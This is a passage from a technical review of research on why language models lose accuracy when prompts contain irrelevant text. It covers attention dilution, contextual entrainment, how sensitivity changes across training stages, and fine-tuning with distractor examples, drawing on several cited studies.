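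$$q > \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon-\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is about 2.2%, below which the training data favour the brittle rule. This is a toy calculation, and real training doesn't simply select the rule with the lowest average error. Still, it gives a reason to expect clean training to produce brittle behaviour rather than merely allow it, and suggests that a modest share of noisy examples could change the outcome.

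Repeated training runs could help distinguish structural conflict from underspecification. If the data favour a brittle rule, every run should produce roughly the same weakness. If the data do not favour one rule, runs that differ only in their random seed should produce models with similar accuracy on clean prompts but different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text affected different questions in different models, which looks more like underspecification. But those models came from different companies and differ in size, architecture and data, so comparing models trained with different seeds would be a much better test.

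### Unintended cues in post-training data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that post-training teaches unintended cues. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If a chunk also has its own vocabulary or layout, the model can learn to produce the behaviour whenever either appears. Post-training data rarely show where a behaviour should not occur.

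The researchers built a tool called SURF to find such failures. It starts with a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large list of prompt attributes taken from the Tulu 3 SFT data, such as "the query is in Russian". A language model writes prompts that combine up to five attributes, the model under test answers them, and a judging model scores how badly each answer fails. SURF is then more likely to reuse attributes from the highest-scoring prompts in the next round. It found failures in every model the researchers tested, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

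A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the source of a failure. A language model listed ten attributes of each prompt and ten of each response in the Tulu 3 SFT data, and the researchers grouped similar prompt attributes. Given a failed response, TURF identifies the attribute most responsible for the failure, retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data, and counts the prompt attributes that occur with them. Tulu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. Of the 1,000 matches for this behaviour, 831 were paired with prompts that used highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

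Such counts show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also changed the data and retrained models. The Tulu 3 mixture contains about 250 questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with responses that reject the premise. The finished model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They trained models on different numbers of these false-premise questions and of true-premise questions in the same format. Using fewer false-premise questions or more true-premise ones made models less likely to reject true claims, and all of the models still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time.

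Another experiment involved the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tulu 3 tends to add to its solutions when a maths problem comes in two parts. More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern. When the researchers removed the phrase from all of them, the trained model never used it, so the tendency did not come from pretraining. When they removed it from only some, the phrase appeared at intermediate rates.

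The invention questions closely resemble the bakery problem. The questions with false premises are consistent with both "reject any question in this format" and "reject a question if its premise is false." These rules give different answers only when the premise is true, so the questions with true premises provide the contrast that the original data lacked, as the problem with the ovens does for arithmetic.

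Murray and colleagues came closest to studying distractors when they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tulu 3's data-extraction tasks, with headings such as "Context:". The headings don't change the correct answers, but Tulu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training data, was nearly unaffected. They did not measure how much accuracy drops when irrelevant passages are added to prompts. They also tested only single-turn responses, and their retraining experiments did not include the full reinforcement-learning stage.

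In one of their side experiments, adding irrelevant text improved the model's behaviour. When the researchers placed earlier exchanges before an invention question, Tulu 3 rejected true facts less often, even if the exchanges were random or were themselves examples of rejection. They suggest that the model had learned its response to this question format only for cases where the question appeared alone. If that is right, earlier text could also weaken useful habits that a model learned from short, clean prompts. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would mean that a model trained without irrelevant context could perform worse even when the distractor contains nothing misleading.

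### Attention dilution

These experiments concern what a model learns from its data. Irrelevant text can also interfere through the way the network processes its input. In an ordinary attention head, each token in the input gets a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points more than each of $n$ other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

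$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n},$$

which is about 0.60 when $n$ is 100, 0.13 when it is 1,000 and 0.015 when it is 10,000. The relevant token keeps the same advantage over every individual competitor, but together the competitors take almost all of the weight. This effect is called attention dilution.

The relevant token needs a score advantage of $\ln n$ over $n$ other tokens to keep half of the attention weight, which is 4.6 when $n$ is 100 and 9.2 when $n$ is 10,000. A model trained on short prompts can do well with the smaller advantage, so dilution is partly compatible with the missing-data explanation. Training on long documents would push the model to learn a larger advantage, even without added distractors.

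Dilution may also explain why hard negatives are more harmful than random text. If the relevant token scores 5 points higher than an ordinary token, it gets $e^5$, or about 148, times as much weight. A misleading token with the same score as the relevant one therefore takes as much weight as 148 ordinary tokens. A birth date in a passage about Lincoln's son could plausibly get such a score when the question asks for Lincoln's own birth date.

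The calculation is too simple to predict how a whole model behaves. Models have many heads in many layers, and later layers can recover information that one head has lost. Heads also don't give every irrelevant token the same score. Dilution alone can hardly explain the effect of very short distractors. Adding 10 tokens to 100 others lowers the weight in this example only from 0.60 to 0.57, yet Zhang and colleagues found some instability with 10 tokens of invented words.

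### Contextual entrainment

Irrelevant words can also influence the output by becoming more likely to appear in it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They measured it with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For a token $t$ and a context $c$, the shift is

$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid c) - \text{logit}(t \mid \text{no context}).$$

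An increase of one point multiplies a token's odds against a token with an unchanged score by about 2.7.

The researchers gave models simple factual sentences to complete, such as "Greece is located on the continent of". They added a statement of the same type ("Japan is in Asia"), an unrelated statement, or one random word before the sentence. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the words in the added text became significantly more likely as completions, even when the text was a random word such as "Promotion". Most of these words started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which often rose by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

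The added text sometimes helped. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russia and the Russian language, its top completions included "Spanish". Although Russian was a distractor, the added sentence showed that the completion should be the name of a language.

To find the source of the effect, Niu and colleagues searched for a small set of attention heads whose removal would increase the score of the correct answer relative to the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Without context, a distracting city had an average rank of 1,757 among possible next tokens. With context, its average rank was 38, or 1,290 when the 36 heads were switched off. Switching them off had only a small effect on most other tasks.

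This is good evidence that those heads cause much of the effect, but there is no simple fix, because different types of fact involved different sets of 30 to 110 heads. Making a distracting word more likely also doesn't necessarily change the answer. In the capital-city test, entrainment made a wrong answer much more likely, but the correct answer remained the most likely, with an average rank of 1.00 both with and without the distracting text.

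The effect of model size on entrainment depends on the added text. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the shift in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve $aN^b$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ determines how fast the shift grows or shrinks. The table shows the change for each tenfold increase in size, calculated from their values of $b$. The examples are for the sentence "The capital of Germany is".

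| Added text | Example | $b$ | Change in the shift per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the question | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −0.330 | −53% |
| Related fact | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | −0.135 | −27% |
| Unrelated fact | The water is warm. | +0.091 | +23% |
| Random word | Calculator. | +0.217 | +65% |

From the smallest to the largest model, the shift fell from 9.69 to 2.30 for false statements and rose from 0.82 to 1.97 for random words. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a second model family. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at copying patterns from the context and also better at rejecting meaningful text that conflicts with what they learned in training. Random words don't conflict with anything learned in training, so only the copying effect applies to them.

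They measured outputs and did not look for these two processes inside the models, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. The largest model is also small by current standards, and the curves may not hold for much larger ones. Even at 13 billion parameters, related facts caused a shift of 3.90, about twice that of random words, so the results don't imply that random text is the greater danger for large models.

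Copying can't explain everything that irrelevant text does. The invented words that Zhang and colleagues used share very little with the questions or answers beyond letters and word fragments, but they still changed the results. They also improved some answers, which would be odd if they only made their own tokens more likely.

One case from that experiment shows a different kind of failure. When asked to compute 22/2 + 9, GPT-5.4 began its response with the wrong answer, 19, both with and without the invented words. Without them, it then worked through the sum, got 20 and changed its answer, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer. The added text seems to have been enough to stop the model from correcting a mistake it was already close to making, even though nothing in that text pointed to 19.

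In the broader results, the correlation between a model's uncertainty about a question and how much its answer changed was 0.21. The highest correlation possible given measurement noise was roughly 0.43. Uncertainty therefore explains some of the change, but many uncertain answers changed little.

### Rival explanations

A lack of distractors in training is one of several possible causes of brittleness. If it is a cause, adding distractors to training prompts should improve results on noisy prompts more than adding the same amount of text that the answer depends on. The table lists predictions that follow from the other explanations but not from this one.

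| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Input length alone | Added text does the same harm whether or not the answer depends on it. |
| Architecture | Different kinds of network trained on the same data differ in robustness, and some weakness remains however many noisy examples they train on. |
| Habits from pretraining | The model is already sensitive to irrelevant text before post-training begins. |
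| Limited ability | Errors occur mainly where relevance is hard to judge, and more capable models make fewer of them even with the same training prompts. |

Length may contribute to the problem, but it can't be the whole explanation, since a single added sentence can do harm. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which filler text, and even blank space, made models less accurate. Blank space contains no misleading facts and no words to copy. But long stretches of it are also rare in training prompts, so missing training data could also explain this result. Training one model on long prompts in which everything matters, and another on equally long prompts with distractors, would better separate the two explanations.

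Architecture may contribute to brittleness because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so every irrelevant token that a head can read has some influence, though it may be tiny. Architecture can't explain why Tulu 3 and Qwen2 reacted so differently to the same headings, since both use the same general type of network. It could still limit what better data can achieve, which a later section discusses for fine-tuning. Kukreja and colleagues name several alternatives to standard attention that might behave differently, but they did not test them.

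The evidence for habits from pretraining is stronger. Contextual entrainment appears in models that have had no post-training, including the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia families, so post-training on clean prompts can't have created this weakness. Copying words from earlier text helps a network predict how a document continues, because documents often repeat their own words.

This rules out the strongest form of the missing-data explanation, that clean post-training is the only source of brittleness. Clean post-training may still fail to remove a habit that noisy prompts would have removed, or it may make the habit worse. Only in the second case should a model become more sensitive to irrelevant context during post-training. Researchers can check this by comparing checkpoints from successive stages. Distractor training would be worthwhile in the first case even if sensitivity never increased.

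Limited ability probably matters most for hard negatives, because deciding whether a passage is relevant can take as much understanding as answering the question. It could explain why larger Qwen3 models did better in NoisyBench, but not why they did worse in DistractionIF. Some failures occur even though the model has the ability it needs. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information recovered part of the lost accuracy, and GPT-5.4's error did not come from being unable to add 11 and 9. To fix errors like these, training has to make a model use an ability it already has, which should take less data than teaching a new one.

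## How sensitivity to irrelevant context changes from one training stage to the next

Zhang and colleagues found that, in three model families, irrelevant text changed a model's answers more after post-training than before it. This is consistent with clean post-training data making models more brittle, but post-training also changes a model's accuracy, confidence and prompt format. Other studies have found that SFT changes which passages a model uses and can greatly improve its recall of facts across a block of distractors.

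### Olmo 3 from pretraining to DPO

Zhang and colleagues used Olmo 3's public checkpoints to test the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model at different stages of its training. Between pretraining and SFT, the model went through midtraining, which continues training on a more selective mixture of text, and then context extension, which uses longer inputs.

At each checkpoint, they put about 1,000 tokens of invented words before 500 questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They began the model's response with "Correct Answer:" and recorded the probability the model gave to the correct letter, rather than sampling answers as before. This removes sampling noise, so they made no correction for chance.

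Instability grew gradually during pretraining as the model became more accurate. It rose sharply early in midtraining, then settled at a lower level while accuracy kept improving. SFT changed accuracy only modestly but substantially raised both measures of instability, INS and WTD. DPO then raised accuracy and both measures. The researchers draw no conclusion about the RLVR stage.

The increase in sensitivity during SFT is the most informative of these results. A model that becomes much more accurate has more correct answers to lose, but SFT changed accuracy too little for this to explain much of the increase. The pattern of affected questions also changed most during midtraining and SFT, so SFT did more than amplify an existing weakness. This is evidence that post-training can itself make a model more sensitive to irrelevant text, beyond failing to remove a habit from pretraining.

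Some of the increase may come from how the researchers measured it. For checkpoints without a chat template, they used a plain layout that labels each turn "User" or "Assistant", while for later checkpoints they used each model's own template. The prompt format therefore probably changed at SFT. This is unlikely to explain the further rise during DPO, since the SFT checkpoint would already have had a template.

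Greater confidence could also raise the scores. Suppose a question has two options, and irrelevant text lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.55 to 0.45. If training then multiplied the model's log-odds by five and changed nothing else, the same text would lower the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. The measured loss would grow from 0.10 to 0.46, even though the text reverses the model's preference in both cases. On questions where the model was already fairly sure, the loss would shrink to almost nothing. Extra confidence would therefore tend to produce large changes on a few questions and little change on the rest. Counting how often the model's preferred option changes would remove this effect, but repeating the comparison with sampled answers wouldn't.

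### Other model families and midtraining data

Zhang and colleagues used the same method to compare two base models with their post-trained versions, and to compare Olmo 3 checkpoints with different midtraining data. All values in the table are percentages or percentage points. The INS and WTD values aren't comparable with the earlier results for GPT-5.5 and other large models, because they are uncorrected and the added text is shorter.

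| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, post-trained | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B, base | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B, post-trained | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B before midtraining | 25.4 | −2.1 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| Midtraining on generative and question-answering data | 44.9 | −1.6 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
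| Midtraining on maths, code and reasoning data | 43.1 | −1.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Midtraining on the final mixture | 47.4 | −2.1 | 6.9 | 22.1 |

The two post-trained models became less stable in different ways. Let $G$ be the total gain on questions that the added text helped and $L$ the total loss on those it hurt, each divided by the number of all questions. INS is $G + L$ and the change in accuracy is $G - L$, so

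$$L = \frac{\text{INS} - (\text{change in accuracy})}{2}.$$

For Qwen, $L$ rose from about 2.4 to 5.4 points while $G$ fell from about 1.4 to 0.9, so post-training mostly made the added text more harmful. For Gemma, $L$ rose from 3.6 to about 4.3 and $G$ from 3.1 to about 4.2, so its answers changed more often in both directions.

Gemma's losses also became more concentrated, as greater confidence would produce. The worst-affected tenth of questions accounted for about 68% of its total loss before post-training and 96% afterwards. Its accuracy also rose by 20 points, so it had more room to fall. Qwen's accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, which makes its higher WTD harder to explain by a rise in accuracy.

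Across the three midtraining mixtures, instability rose with accuracy. The final mixture balances the two kinds of data more evenly yet produced the most instability, so a mixture's effect is not a simple average of the effects of its parts. But accuracy can also rise without more instability. Midtraining on maths, code and reasoning data raised accuracy by almost 18 points from near chance, while INS barely changed and WTD fell slightly. These results suggest that training data affect sensitivity to irrelevant text, but they don't show which property of the data matters.

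### Which contexts SFT makes a model use

In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) studied how training changes the kinds of context a model uses. They tested Llama and OLMo 2 models (1 to 8 billion parameters) after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B on the SFT and DPO data for OLMo-2-1B to save checkpoints within those two stages.

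Two of the three test sets pair questions with contexts that contradict what the model learned in pretraining. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the context, so accuracy measures how often the model uses the context. In the third set, DRUID, the model must judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

For each characteristic of a context, such as its length, they calculated the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen example the model got right has a higher value than a randomly chosen example it got wrong, counting ties as half:

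$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(v^+ > v^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(v^+ = v^-),$$

where $v^+$ and $v^-$ are the two values. Suppose a model answers correctly with contexts of 300 and 500 characters and incorrectly with contexts of 400 and 900. Of the four possible pairs, the correct example has the longer context in only one, 500 against 400. The AUROC is 0.25, which means the model tends to use shorter contexts. A value of 0.5 would mean that length has no such relation to accuracy.

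During SFT, models increasingly favoured contexts that shared more words with the question, had lower perplexity and were shorter, consistently across the models and datasets. The paper's abstract lists "high length" among the favoured features, but its results and conclusion describe a preference for shorter contexts. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy stayed between about 0.8 and 0.9 on the two question-answering sets throughout training, so SFT changed which contexts the model used without making it use context more often.

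The passage with the birth date of Lincoln's son is short and fluent, and it shares the name Lincoln and the subject of birth with the question. Models came to favour these features, so SFT may make a model more likely to use hard negatives. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't test how often a model takes an answer from a passage it should ignore. The contexts in both question-answering sets contain the answer they count as correct.

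The same preferences can't easily explain why instability rose in Olmo 3. Strings of invented words are not fluent and share almost no words with the question, so a model that had only learned to favour fluent, question-like text should have become less sensitive to them.

### What DPO changes

DPO returned the preferences that Llama-3.2-1B had developed during SFT to about their levels before SFT, but in Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the preference for contexts that share words with the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference data, which came from OLMo 2 for the smaller model and Tulu 3 for the larger one.

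The table shows the average word overlap and entity overlap for the chosen and rejected responses. Each response appears to have been treated as the context and its prompt as the query. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Entity overlap is the share of names and other entities in the prompt that also appear in the response.

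| Characteristic | 1B model's data, chosen | 1B model's data, rejected | 8B model's data, chosen | 8B model's data, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.161 |
| Entity overlap | 0.409 | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.354 |
| Flesch reading ease | 46.5 | 40.1 | 45.3 | −165.7 |
| Length in characters | 1,844.4 | 1,844.5 | 1,727.3 | 1,705.3 |

According to the paper, the sign of the difference between chosen and rejected responses broadly predicts whether the AUROC after DPO is above or below 0.5. Chosen responses had more word overlap in both datasets, so the sign can't explain why DPO weakened the preference for overlap in one model and strengthened it in the other. The difference was about four times as large in the 8B model's data, so the magnitude of the difference may matter. But the models also differed in size and SFT data, and two datasets are too few to separate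 these explanations.

The average Flesch reading-ease score of −165.7 could have come from a few responses with long stretches of code or unbroken text, because the score depends on word and sentence length and has no lower limit. The relation between preference data and AUROC was also less consistent on DRUID. RLVR mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects.

If the explanation is right, developers could reduce unwanted preferences by choosing pairs of responses with similar word overlap, fluency and length. But this wouldn't teach models to resist distractors unless the rejected responses also contained errors caused by distractors.

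### When SFT reduces reliance on context

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that a model's overall reliance on context can rise early in SFT and then fall. They trained Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on Tulu, UltraChat or Alpaca, and measured how often the models followed a context that contradicted facts they had memorized, such as one implying that the capital of France was Lyon. For Llama-2-7B trained on Tulu, reliance on context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Meanwhile, its scores on standard tests kept improving.

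The experiments ruled out some simple causes of the fall. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals, but removing them didn't prevent the fall on a test about capitals. Training only on the 30% or so of Alpaca examples that include a context didn't prevent it either. Removing the quarter of those examples whose responses the model could predict best without the context almost eliminated the fall.

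One of the paper's illustrations shows why this works. A training example says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument she played. The model learned nothing about Emmy in pretraining, so it needs the context to answer. Another example asks the same question about Einstein, whose violin playing the model may have learned about in pretraining. Both contexts contain the answer, but only the first example strongly trains the model to use the context.

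The example with more influence changes during training. If the model gives the correct answer probability $p$, gradient descent on the loss $-\log p$ pushes up that answer's logit in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.1 for Emmy and 0.7 for Einstein. Then $1-p$ is 0.9 for Emmy and 0.3 for Einstein, so the Emmy example has more influence and the model learns to use the context. Later, $p$ might be 0.98 for Emmy and 0.9 for Einstein. Then $1-p$ is 0.02 for Emmy and 0.1 for Einstein, so the Einstein example has more influence. Its loss can fall further if the model attends more to Einstein's name, which already points to the right answer.

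Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. They considered a question for which the context gives answer $c$ but the model remembers answer $a$, and tracked

$$M = \frac{P(c)}{P(c)+P(a)},$$

the share of probability that goes to the context's answer. With a suitable learning rate, $M$ rises after the first training step and falls after the second. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, although they make no causal claim about this.

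Examples like the one about Einstein give the model some practice at ignoring context, but the text it learns to ignore is true and contains the answer. The model learns to rely more on memory in general. This could protect it from a misleading passage on a familiar subject, but could also make it miss useful evidence elsewhere.

Training on contexts that contradict the model's memory had a similar trade-off. When the researchers added a set of these examples 10% the size of Alpaca, the model relied more on context in a test with altered biographies, but it didn't get better at following instructions to finish a famous quotation with an unexpected word. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 62% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test with factually correct contexts.

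### How the findings fit together

SFT can reduce a model's average reliance on context while increasing its preference for certain contexts. Suppose a model uses both fluent and awkward passages 80% of the time before SFT, and afterwards uses fluent passages 85% of the time and awkward ones 55%. If the two kinds are equally common, average use falls from 80% to 70%, while the gap in use between fluent and awkward passages grows from zero to 30 percentage points.

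No single experiment has shown both effects, though. Wangsajaya and colleagues used one of the test sets from the earlier study and saw no large fall in accuracy. Their model and training data were different, and they saved SFT checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, so they could have missed an early peak.

The form of a false statement can also make a large difference to how often a model follows it. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on facts such as Lionel Messi's sport. For Messi, the false context was either a single sentence saying that he plays basketball or a short passage that also described his NBA career. The table shows how often each model followed the false context.

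| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to reject a false claim stated in a single sentence, but it offered little protection against a coherent passage making the same claim. The passages were longer, so the models don't simply follow the shortest context. The passages also repeated the claim and added supporting details, which may have mattered more than length.

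Pandere and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that influence whether a model follows the context or its memory. The ten most important heads were largely the same before and after tuning. In the base models, switching off the five heads that contributed most to following the context made the models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Switching off random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. Tuning seems to have changed how strongly the models used existing heads rather than created new ones. This fits the evidence from contextual entrainment that some sensitivity to context begins in pretraining and later training can strengthen or weaken it.

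### Recall across irrelevant text

Tests that hide a fact in unrelated text are closer to the problem of distractors. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models on 400 such tests each. Most models made more errors after tuning, but removing the chat template reduced the errors. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the target words with its template and 95.8% without it, so it evidently hadn't lost the ability to find the fact.

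The template also reduced models' attention to the user's text. Artificially raising this attention increased Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall to 93.8%, so lower attention probably caused part of the loss in recall. But the user's text includes both the hidden fact and the filler around it, so the model may have been using less of the prompt without becoming worse at distinguishing the fact from the filler.

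Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn this from SFT examples they can answer without the context, and found that examples requiring the context were rare in common open datasets. Their explanation closely resembles the one for context-parametric inversion. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, similarly found that models trained on examples with context attended more to the supplied text and relied less on memory.

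In one counterexample, SFT improved a model's recall across irrelevant text. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo-2-7B a list that paired names with tasks, followed by a block of distractor tokens and a question about one name. The base model failed 194 of 400 trials. After SFT it failed 58, after DPO 49 and after RLVR 48.

The result is limited evidence of resistance to distractors. Ravulapalli and Chadha report no corresponding counts without the distractor block, so the model may have become better at remembering pairs. They also say that some of the data and code behind their post-training results are missing from the public release.

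Later training can reverse such gains. With a list of ten pairs, a separate Olmo 3 model's recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The rewards came from code, so recalling arbitrary pairs may have had little effect on them.

The apparent conflict with the Olmo 3 results from Zhang and colleagues is partly due to differences between the tasks. A model has to read the prompt closely to recall a pair, but it can answer an MMLU question while ignoring everything before it. SFT could therefore improve recall from the prompt and still make answers to standalone questions less stable.

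### Separating the effect of the data

None of these studies varied only whether the training prompts contained distractors, so their comparisons between stages can't isolate the effect of distractors in the training data. The SFT checkpoint differs from the one before it in its training examples, response style and often its prompt format, and its accuracy may differ too.

The scoring method can also change the conclusion. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) tested reworded instructions rather than irrelevant context. SFT reduced sensitivity to rewording by 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but had no clear effect at 8 billion. On a product-search task, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to become more sensitive after SFT when scored on its free-form answers, but not when scored on the probabilities of the two possible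 labels. The Olmo 3 comparison also used answer probabilities, so it would be worth checking with free-form answers.

To isolate the effect of distractors, researchers need to train copies of one checkpoint on the same questions and responses, adding distractors to the prompts for only some copies. If instability rises only in the copies trained without distractors, their absence is the likely cause. If it rises equally in all copies, the cause is probably something else that SFT changes, such as prompt format or confidence.

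## Supervised fine-tuning with distractors

Adding distractors to SFT prompts while keeping the original responses makes models better at ignoring similar distractors. In the best-controlled experiment so far, it more than doubled a small model's accuracy on noisy arithmetic problems without reducing its accuracy on clean ones. There is much less evidence that the benefit extends to new kinds of distractor, and this training can also make a model ignore relevant text.

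### Making a training example

Suppose a training set contains the lamp order without the sister's delivery charge, and a response that reaches 65 dollars. A developer adds the sister's charge, checks that the answer is still 65, and keeps the response as it was. The new example then joins the clean ones in the training set. If a share $q$ of the examples contain distractors, training minimises

$$(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + q\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x, c)\big],$$

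where $x$ is a clean prompt, $y$ its response and $c$ a distractor. This has the same form as the earlier formula for the average error in training, except that the developer now chooses $q$ instead of leaving it to chance. The clean examples keep the model from learning that part of every prompt is useless.

Shbita, Hind and colleagues at IBM (2026) used this procedure on a large scale in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*. They made 133,000 variants of 67,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly. Each variant has one to three extra instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data from other examples, and all variants of an example have the same target response. The variants make up about 3% of the 4.4 million SFT examples but only 1.2% of the tokens.

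The LLMON format labels every instruction and piece of data, and each prompt names the ones to use. Ordinary prompts don't do this, so the model has the harder task of judging relevance for itself. Shbita and colleagues also test mainly for resistance to planted commands, so their results don't show what the irrelevant data contributed.

Developers can easily check that random text leaves the answer unchanged, because it rarely bears on the question. Text that resembles the question is harder to check. In the lamp problem, a sentence about free delivery on orders over 50 dollars looks like a distractor, but it removes the shopper's 5-dollar delivery charge and changes the answer from 65 to 60. If the developer misses this and keeps 65 as the target, the example trains the model to ignore relevant text. For factual questions, Amiraz and colleagues discard any passage that contains the reference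 answer or from which a separate model can infer it. This filter still keeps passages that contain a correct answer the dataset doesn't list.

The kind of distractor affects what the model learns. A model may be able to reject random text by its topic alone, but a hard negative forces it to compare details such as names and dates. A distractor that never misleads the model adds little to the loss, so it teaches the model little. Unlike GRPO, SFT can use a distractor that misleads the model on every attempt, because it trains on the correct response, where the loss is large.

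Developers usually shuffle distractors among the relevant text, because if the distractor is always the last sentence, a model can fit the training data just as well by ignoring the last sentence as by judging relevance. The best share of noisy examples is uncertain. The threshold in the earlier toy calculation depended on assumed error rates, and most experiments on real models have compared only a few mixtures.

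### A controlled test with arithmetic problems

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, came close to isolating the effect of distractors in training. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 generated word problems each and varied only the distractors. They don't say whether the copies saw the same underlying problems, but one program generated all the problems from the same templates.

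Each problem in the test set GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context) starts as a graph. The nodes are quantities, and an arrow from one to another means the second depends on the first. A program picks a path of quantities leading to the answer, then attaches unused quantities that nothing on the path depends on. Finally, it turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

In one problem, Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets and Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The question is how many Zion Markets Science Park has, and the answer is 4. One distractor states that Arts Campus has two more Seafood City supermarkets than Science Park has Zion Markets. It looks relevant because it mentions the quantity in question, but it isn't needed to solve the problem. In the hard version, 14 of the 16 statements are irrelevant. Nobody has to check that the distractors leave the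 answer unchanged, because the way the program builds the graph guarantees it.

Off-the-shelf models did worse on these problems with more distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the working was right. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 4 × 4 is 1, so these scores are weak evidence about ordinary arithmetic.

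The training problems took 2 to 15 steps. The researchers tested each copy on problems of the same length and on harder ones with 16 to 22 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each copy solved with every step correct.

| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, clean | 2–15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
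| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| All three levels | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

On problems of familiar length, distractors lowered the score of the copy trained on clean problems by 46 points, and that of the copy trained on hard distractors by only 4. The two did equally well on clean problems, so a clean test set would not have revealed the difference. This is the strongest evidence so far that a lack of distractors in training can make a model brittle. On problems with distractors, most of the clean-trained copy's errors came from using the wrong quantities. It chose the right quantities and relations in 41.3% of these problems, and arithmetic mistakes alone account for less than a tenth of its failures.

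The results for light and medium distractors are strange. Light distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems from 82.0% to 67.3%, although the light training set is nearly clean. By the paper's definition, a light problem has at most two distractors if it takes two steps, and none if it takes eleven or more. The hard set did not lower accuracy on clean problems, though it should have done more harm than the light set if distractors interfere with learning. Yang and colleagues trained only once per condition, so chance differences between runs may explain part of this pattern. Chance may also explain why hard distractors worked better than a mixture of levels. It is unlikely to explain the gap between training with and without distractors, which is at least 29 points on noisy problems of familiar length.

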